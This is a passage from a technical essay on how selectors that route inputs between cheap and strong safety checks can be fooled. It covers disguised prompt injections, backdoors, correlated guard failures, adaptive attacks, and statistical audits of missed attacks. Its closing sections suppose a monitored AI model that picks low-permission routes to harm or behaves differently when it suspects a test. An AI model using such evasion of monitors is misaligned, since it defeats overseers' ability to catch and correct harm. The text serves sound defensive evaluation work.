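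Elbakoury and colleagues make this distinction for routers that choose models. They describe risk as a policy decision about how much harm from failure is acceptable. They say most production systems handle it with a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of question to the strongest model, whatever the difficulty classifier predicts. In their example, a cheap model meets a target of 99% accuracy across all questions but fails every question about one type of drug interaction.

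The same reasoning applies to checks. Let *q* be the selector's estimate of the probability that an input is harmful, *L* the damage it could do, and *c* the cost of the strong check. If the weak and strong checks have detection rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the strong check is worth running when

$$q\,L\,(p_2-p_1) > c$$

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000, the detection rates are 30% and 90%, and the strong check costs 5 cents. For an agent that can do at most $100 of damage, the expected benefit of the strong check is $0.0006, so the selector skips it. For an agent that can transfer $1 million, the benefit is $6. A disguise can lower *q* but not *L*, so to avoid the strong check in the second case, the attacker would have to bring the selector's estimate of *q* below one in 12 million.

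If *q* is unreliable, a fixed rule is safer still, such as running the strong check on every action that can move money. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a hard constraint wherever the strongest model is mandatory, because a formula that only penalizes poor quality can still select a cheaper option. The overhead depends on how much traffic the rule covers. If it covers 10% of actions, the strong check alone uses an average of 2.5 units per action in the earlier example, and most of the actions it checks are harmless. False alarms will also disproportionately affect important work.

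This rule makes it harder for an attacker to change how an input looks while keeping the harm. An attack that needs to move money, for example, can't give up the permission to do so. The rule helps less when the harm lies in the text itself, because the text is then the only evidence of how harmful the input might be. OpenAI's topic classifier, for instance, judges whether a message concerns biology, and an attacker can try to disguise the topic. An attacker may also split a task into steps that each use only minor permissions.

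### Base selection on facts the attacker does not control

A selector that reads the attacker's text lets the attacker influence the route. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a user could tell the router to classify a message as easy. They advise basing routes on instructions from the application and on validated information, such as the account tier, the task type declared by the calling software, and a list of mandatory overrides. They don't mention an agent's permissions, but these also qualify if the platform records them and a prompt can't change them.

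ROPE provides some evidence for this approach. Its router never reads the emails and web pages in which injected text arrives, and its rules depend on where a value came from, not on how the surrounding text is worded. Ma and colleagues tested it against an automated attacker that rewrote the injected text over six rounds. They ran the same attack on DRIFT, a defense that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions fit the user's intent. With one agent model, rewording raised the attack's success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had a negligible effect on ROPE.

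Bhatti and Vaddina provide weaker evidence. They recorded no successful attacks under four policies that restrict an agent's actions. However, the logs are consistent with the model having recognized the attacks itself, so the policies may have contributed little.

The main drawback is that legitimate information often arrives through channels an attacker can also use. In one of ROPE's test tasks, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE can't tell a genuine bill from an altered one, so it refuses the payment. In 83 of 411 runs without an attack, the task failed after a refusal of this kind. A selector based on permissions could escalate such cases instead of blocking them, but normal and fraudulent payments use the same permission, so both would get the strong check.

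Like the previous rule, this one stops an attacker from changing the route by changing the input's appearance. How much it helps depends on the attacker. Someone who injects text into a web page usually can't change the user's request or the agent's permissions. An outside user, however, writes the request and may be able to pay for a higher account tier. A monitored model can't grant itself new permissions if the platform is secure, but it can choose a way to do harm that needs fewer permissions.

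### Escalate when checks disagree

If several checks that need little compute examine the same input, and one flags it while the others don't, the disagreement may be a reason to run the strong check. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025) used this idea in *Backdoor or Manipulation?* to protect systems that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The attacks were mainly backdoors, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later attaches it to a node to make the system mislabel it.

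The system contains up to 48 small models, called experts. In a standard version, one such attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts. However, the router sent fewer than 20% of altered nodes to experts that resisted the attack. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the experts to rely on different parts of the graph, then used disagreement to find nodes that an attacker might have altered. They measured it as

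$$s(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(y_n \,\|\, \bar{y}\right)$$

Here *y<sub>n</sub>* lists the probabilities that expert *n* assigns to the possible labels, and *ȳ* is the average over all *N* experts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are equal. The disagreement is 1.09 if three checks put the probability of harm at 5%, 10% and 90%, but only 0.01 if they put it at 5%, 5% and 10%.

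Feng and colleagues treated a node as suspicious if its disagreement score was more than one standard deviation above the average, and trained the router to rely less on the majority's answer for such nodes. With this training, the average success rate of backdoor attacks across runs was at most 3.2% on each of four datasets. The system uses disagreement only to train its router, but a monitor could use the same score to escalate inputs as they arrive.

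Such a monitor would have to run all the lightweight checks on every input, and it could escalate a lot of traffic. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of inputs would be more than one standard deviation above average. An attacker might increase that share. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models reject harmless requests, and similar inputs could overload the strong check with false disagreements.

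A disagreement trigger helps when the weak check would miss the remaining harm, but only if at least one low-compute check detects it. If every check gives a disguised attack a 5% chance of being harmful, the disagreement is 0, as it is for a harmless question with identical scores.

Shared blind spots like this do occur. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding harmless Wikipedia documents to an input made guard models more likely to judge it safe, so they raised fewer false alarms but also missed more unsafe content. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts from one version of an attack passed four guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average. If all four read the same prompts, at least 28% of the prompts must have passed every classifier, because four classifiers that each flag 18% on average can flag at most 72% between them. The share could be as high as 82% if they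 all flagged the same prompts.

More checks help if they make different mistakes. When Feng and colleagues used 12 experts instead of 48, one attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the datasets. A monitor with only three or four checks that use little compute has less variety, so it matters more that the checks examine different evidence, such as the wording of a request, the model's activations and the actions an agent takes.

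### Treat a neighbourhood without attacks as unknown

A look-up selector can score each check by the share of attacks it caught in the region of competence, instead of by overall accuracy. A filter that allows everything then scores 0 whenever the region contains an attack. If the region contains no attacks, no check has a score, and the selector should treat the input as unknown and run the strong check.

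Cruz and colleagues describe a method with a similar fallback, DES-P, which selects every classifier that does better than random guessing on the neighbours. If there are none, the whole pool votes. That wouldn't be enough here, and the fallback has to depend on detection instead, because a filter that allows everything is right on all seven harmless neighbours and so easily beats random guessing.

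The difficulty is that a lot of traffic would count as unknown. The table shows how often seven neighbours would include no attacks if attacks were spread evenly through a large reference set.

| Attacks in the reference set | Inputs with no attack among seven neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

With 1% attacks, running the filter on everything and the large model on unknown inputs would take 24.3 units on average, almost as much as running the large model on everything. Real attacks also cluster, so routine requests would have even fewer attacks nearby. Adding more attacks to the reference set lowers the average, but only if some resemble everyday traffic.

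FIRE-DES++, by Cruz and colleagues, instead takes an equal number of neighbours from each class for each input, however far away they are. Suppose a selector finds the four nearest harmless inputs and the four nearest attacks. A filter that allows everything classifies 4 of the 8 correctly. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate is expected to classify 7.4 correctly, so the selector will usually prefer it. In tests on 64 datasets, the complete method, which also removes noisy examples, improved all eight selection techniques tested.

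Scoring a filter on the nearest attacks, however distant, leaves fewer inputs unknown, but those attacks may be too different from the input to be informative. A filter that catches obvious fraud requests could get a perfect score on a group of similar tax questions and still miss a disguised fraud request. A compromise is to treat the input as unknown if the nearest attacks are beyond some distance, though this brings back some of the extra escalation.

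This rule stops the attacker from benefiting simply because the reference set contains no similar attacks. But catching a few attacks is weak evidence that a check is reliable. If a check caught all three attacks in a region, the defender can be 95% confident only that its detection rate there is above about 37%, even assuming that future attacks resemble those three. The attacker can also look for a region where the weak check has a good record and try a kind of harm that is missing from the stored attacks.

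### Why escalating unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Another common proposal is to measure how much each input differs from past traffic and escalate those that look unusual. This helps against attacks that use new wording, such as those that got past GuardChain's word-based classifier. But it also escalates more harmless inputs whenever harmless traffic changes, for example when a company launches a product and thousands of customers ask about it for the first time.

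The rule compensates for examples missing from the reference set only when an attack looks unlike everything in the set. A successfully disguised attack resembles inputs already in the set, so the rule does not help against it.

Feng and colleagues tested a filter that removes unusual-looking nodes. They ran it against GTA, an early backdoor attack, and DPGBA, which trains its patterns to resemble normal data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

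| Dataset | GTA, no defense | GTA, with filter | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 33% | 90% | 95% |
| Pubmed | 100% | 19% | 91% | 89% |
| Flickr | 100% | 3% | 100% | 11% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 96% | 11% | 96% | 98% |

The filter reduced GTA's success on every dataset, although the results on Cora and Pubmed varied widely between runs. It made almost no difference to DPGBA on three of the four datasets but did reduce its success on Flickr, so an attempt to blend in can fail. Both attacks target graph classifiers by planting training data, and a filter for prompts or agent actions may perform differently. But a defender who tested such a filter only against conspicuous attacks like GTA would greatly overestimate its protection against mimicry.

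## How to test a selector for this weakness

A test can only reveal this weakness if some of its attacks look easy to the selector. The best evidence that a selector is safe is that few attacks succeed even when the attackers know how it selects checks, and that running every check would have stopped few of the attacks that did succeed.

Average accuracy is poor evidence because harmless inputs dominate the average, so a selector can misroute every attack and still score close to 100%. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured a similar effect in one of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detectors, using 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation and 778 clean ones. The detector's calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the true frequency of attacks, was 0.062 over the whole set, low enough to pass an ordinary audit. On the 60 attacks alone it was 0.907, so the detector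 gave them an average probability of about 9% of being attacks.

### Three numbers to report

A test report should give three numbers for the attacks alone:

- the miss rate on each route, meaning the share of attacks on that route that get through;
- the share of attacks that the selector sends to the easy route;
- the selector's own contribution, meaning the share of all attacks that get through but that the full pool of checks would have caught.

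The first two determine the overall miss rate. If a share *w<sub>r</sub>* of attacks goes to route *r*, where the miss rate is *m<sub>r</sub>*, then

$$\text{overall miss rate} = \sum_r w_r\, m_r$$

To get the third number, the tester has to run every check on every test attack, including the checks the route skips. A company can usually do this for a few thousand test inputs even if it can't for all its traffic.

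### A thousand test attacks

Suppose a company tests the chat service from the earlier examples. The easy route runs only the small filter, the hard route runs the filter and the large model, and one flag blocks the message. These are the outcomes for 1,000 attacks:

| Route | Small filter | Large model | Attacks | Result with routes | Result with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | flags | would flag | 110 | blocked | blocked |
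| easy | flags | would pass | 10 | blocked | blocked |
| easy | passes | would flag | 150 | missed | blocked |
| easy | passes | would pass | 30 | missed | missed |
| hard | flags | flags | 480 | blocked | blocked |
| hard | flags | passes | 20 | blocked | blocked |
| hard | passes | flags | 165 | blocked | blocked |
| hard | passes | passes | 35 | missed | missed |

The selector sent 300 attacks (30%) to the easy route, which missed 180 of them (60%). The hard route missed 35 of the other 700 (5%). In total, 215 attacks (21.5%) got through. The large model would have caught 150 of these, so the selector accounts for 15 of the 21.5 percentage points. The other 65 attacks pass both checks, so only better checks would stop them.

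Miss rates by route can mislead without the share of attacks sent to each route. Suppose a test team rewords the same 1,000 attacks, and the selector now sends 900 of them to the easy route. The filter misses 522 of those (58%), and the hard route misses four of the other 100 (4%). Both miss rates have fallen, yet 526 attacks get through instead of 215.

A company also needs a rule for interpreting the counts. *ACTIS* (2026), a paper on cascades that filter data, calls a system sound if the whole 95% confidence interval for its failure rate lies below the allowed limit, unsound if the whole interval lies above it, and inconclusive otherwise. With a limit of 5%, the easy route in the first test is unsound. The hard route is inconclusive, because 35 misses in 700 attacks give an interval from about 3.5% to 6.9%.

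A selector that escalates every input would cause no missed attacks itself, so the report should also give the false alarm rate and the computation used. If one check can overrule another, a route may catch some attacks that the full pool would miss. The tester should count these attacks separately, because subtracting them from the misses the selector causes would hide some of its errors.

### Familiar sources and new families

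The easiest test to pass uses attacks from the same sources as the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. When every collection supplied both training and test prompts, the probe for one model ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one collection at a time, it did so 91.2% of the time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

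Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the label right just by recognising the source. Familiar sources also help a look-up selector, because a test attack from a familiar source tends to have stored attacks among its nearest neighbours, while a disguised attack has none.

A harder test withholds whole types of attacks from training. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier that was 100% accurate on a random split of its data. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set in which most of the attacks belonged to three withheld types. The classifier caught only 18.2% of the attacks in one of these types, which disguised instructions with encodings or altered spelling. Adding 24 examples of two withheld types to the training data raised its score on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A type of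 attack therefore no longer tests how well a classifier handles new attacks once developers train on even a few examples of it.

Testing a selector requires removing the attack family from the weak check's training data, the selector's reference set and the data used to set thresholds. The strong check should not have trained on the family either. If it did, it will catch attacks that it would miss if they were new, and the selector's contribution will look too large. This may have happened in the GuardChain experiment.

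*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average when each of four families was held out in turn. All four families try to extract an application's hidden instructions, so they may be similar enough that training on three teaches a detector to catch the fourth. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard reduced the success of one kind of attack to 3% but let 19% of another kind through, even though the second kind had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Testers should therefore report results separately for each family.

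### A baseline that nobody could have chosen

A selector also has to do better than a simpler policy, such as always using the same check. The tester must choose that check without looking at the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect of breaking this rule, using routers that choose which language model answers a request. Their main figures come from an experiment with 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories.

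A fair baseline is the single model that did best on the training data, while a hindsight baseline is the one that does best on the test data. As reported earlier, the gap between their rates of harmful output is 0.003 to 0.030 with random splits and 0.045 to 0.113 with whole categories held out. The hindsight result is called a false floor because no real deployment could count on reaching it.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a router. These are the rates with all 44 models available and whole categories held out:

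| Policy | Harmful output |
|---|---|
| One model, chosen on the test data | 0.0% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| One model, chosen on the training data | 11.3% |

The router looks like a failure compared with the first policy, but an improvement of about three points compared with the last. Nearly all of that average gain came from using a different rule to pick one fixed model, rather than from matching models to requests. In 82% to 91% of the smaller pools tested, the router gave every held-out request to the model that the honest baseline had chosen.

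The effect was large on only one of seven collections of harmful requests, and the figure of 0.113 fell to 0.012 when one of the two automated judges alone decided what counted as harmful. With random splits, the router beat even the hindsight baseline, so routing can help when future requests resemble past ones.

If a selector of checks sends every held-out attack down one route, the test result measures only that route and gives no evidence that the selector can tell attacks apart. Testers should report how often this happens.

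### Attacks adapted to the selector

Attacks from a new family may not test for selector mimicry, because they may look strange to the selector rather than routine. The hardest test therefore uses attacks that an authorised team has adapted to the selector on an isolated copy of the system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

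The test measures how far *C*, the selector's chance of flagging an attack, falls when someone tries to lower it. Each adapted attack needs an unadapted version with the same harmful goal, so that the difference between the two results comes from the adaptation. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a similar comparison that kept the attack families, the number of samples and the three rounds of refinement fixed. Its results varied by category, which a single average would have hidden. Against adapted attacks, its guard lowered the success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% in the privacy and data flow category, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult category.

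Every adapted attack ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The attack no longer does harm | The disguise removed what made it dangerous |
| The selector escalates it | The disguise did not fool the selector |
| It gets the easy route, but the weak check flags it | The weak check recognises the remaining harm |
| It gets the easy route and gets through | The selector contributed if the strong check would have caught it |

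An escalated attack that still gets through counts as a miss on the hard route. Someone outside the test team should judge whether the harm remains. Biswas ran indirect injections against a language model protected only by the detector, and only 41% changed what the model did. The attacks that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught, so the misses were not simply failed attacks.

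If the team fails, the result applies only to the methods it used and the number of attempts it made. Three hundred failed attacks don't prove that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, because a real attacker does not draw attacks at random from the team's collection. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend stating in advance what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they cover, using third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and repeating the assessment regularly. A selector needs a new test whenever its reference set changes, because the change can affect how it routes inputs.

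### Forcing attacks onto the easy route

A company can also examine the effects of a fooled selector without working out how to fool it. Bhatti and Vaddina assume an adversary can force a fraction *α* of requests onto the branch of a cascade that uses less compute. They did not run an attack that does this.

The table of 1,000 attacks contains everything needed for this stress test. Forcing an attack off the hard route matters only if the filter passes it and the large model would have caught it, which is true of 165 attacks. If the adversary forces a random fraction *α* of all attacks onto the easy route, the expected miss rate is

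$$21.5\% + 16.5\% \times \alpha$$

When *α* is 0, this is the result of the ordinary test. When *α* is 1, only the filter checks each attack, and the miss rate is 38%.

The values between the two endpoints understate what a skilled attacker could do. An attacker who knew which 165 attacks to divert could reach the full 38% by diverting only those, 16.5% of the total, while diverting the same number at random would give about 24%. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore trust only the endpoints.

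The worst case is higher than 38%, because that figure applies only if the disguise leaves the filter's detection rate unchanged. In the earlier example, the reworded attacks had a miss rate of 52.6% because the filter also detected them less often. A tester should repeat the calculation with the adapted attacks.

The result of full forcing depends entirely on how good the cheap model is. When Bhatti and Vaddina set *α* to 1 for 13 cascades, 12 still produced no harmful outcomes because their cheap model was safe by itself. In the other, the rate of harm rose from 0.27% to 5.94%. Partial forcing also made some cascades look cheaper to run, so a fall in monitoring costs may be a sign of an attack.

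### Auditing live traffic

Once the system is in use, the company can run the strong check on a random sample of the inputs that took the easy route and passed. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they have not yet seen. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

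For an audit, the rule also needs the strong check's detection rate *d*, because a check that misses some attacks finds fewer than the sample contains:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

Suppose a million inputs a day pass on the easy route, and the company audits a random 2%, or 20,000. If it finds nothing and the strong check is perfect, there could still be about 150 harmful inputs in the million. If the strong check catches 90% of attacks, the bound is about 167. The table shows how the bound changes with the size of the audit:

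| Audit that finds nothing | Inputs audited | Bound per million if *d* = 1 | Bound per million if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for one day | 20,000 | 150 | 167 |
| 10% for one day | 100,000 | 30 | 33 |
| 2% for 30 days | 600,000 | 5 | 5.6 |

Attacks are rare, so even a bound of 150 per million can allow some to get through. If 100 attacks got through in a day, a 2% audit with a perfect check would miss all of them 13% of the time.

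To estimate a miss rate, the company must compare the bound on missed attacks with the number it caught. Suppose it catches 85 a day. After one clean audit, the miss rate could be as high as 150 out of 235, or 64%. After 30 clean days, at most about 150 attacks got through that month, compared with 2,550 caught, so the miss rate is below about 6%. That figure is a monthly average, so the company can't infer much from it about a disguise that first appeared on the last day.

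The arithmetic applies only if the company draws inputs independently. Inputs from the same account tend to be alike, so if the company samples whole accounts instead, 20,000 inputs from 200 accounts provide much less information than 20,000 independent draws.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on systems that shortlist relevant items, recommends calculating the overall bound directly from the items a system excluded. Combining separate bounds for each component gives a looser bound, which is useful mainly for finding which component is at fault.

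### When the audit misses the same attacks

The formula has no finite bound when *d* is 0, so an audit can't bound the rate of attacks that the strong check can't recognise. Biswas found a blind spot of this kind for instructions that are hidden in documents and redirect a model without any harmful wording. Three detectors from two vendors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 80.5%. If that judge were the strong check in the audit, the bound for these attacks would be about 770 per million, but a company that used a 90% detection rate measured on other attacks would report 167.

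Part of the judge's problem was its threshold. It still gave a hidden instruction a higher score than a clean document about 91% of the time, but most of the scores fell below the cutoff that Biswas set using a different kind of prompt. An audit can use a lower threshold than a system that blocks messages, because a false alarm in an audit takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a user.

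A second model may miss the same attacks as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that judges of agents' actions share errors even when they come from different vendors.

Reading different evidence may help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes a monitor that approved fraudulent payments only when the attack was in the document it read. Other monitors reading the same document also failed. But when attacks made the monitor reject good payments, monitors reading other sources failed too. An audit should therefore include some evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the text, such as customers' reports of fraud or a record of which files an agent deleted.

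A company that audits its own AI agents can sample real work after the session ends, so the model has nothing to react to. But the company still has to estimate *d*, usually from staged tests, and a model that suspects a test may make fewer or different attempts. A test team can instead write harmful actions itself and measure how many the strong check catches. That gives a detection rate for the team's disguises, which may be worse than the model's, and it doesn't show how often the model would try.

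An audit can come back clean either because the model never attempts harm or because the strong check can't recognise its attempts. If the company keeps the session logs, it can search past work again when it learns of a new way to disguise such attempts.
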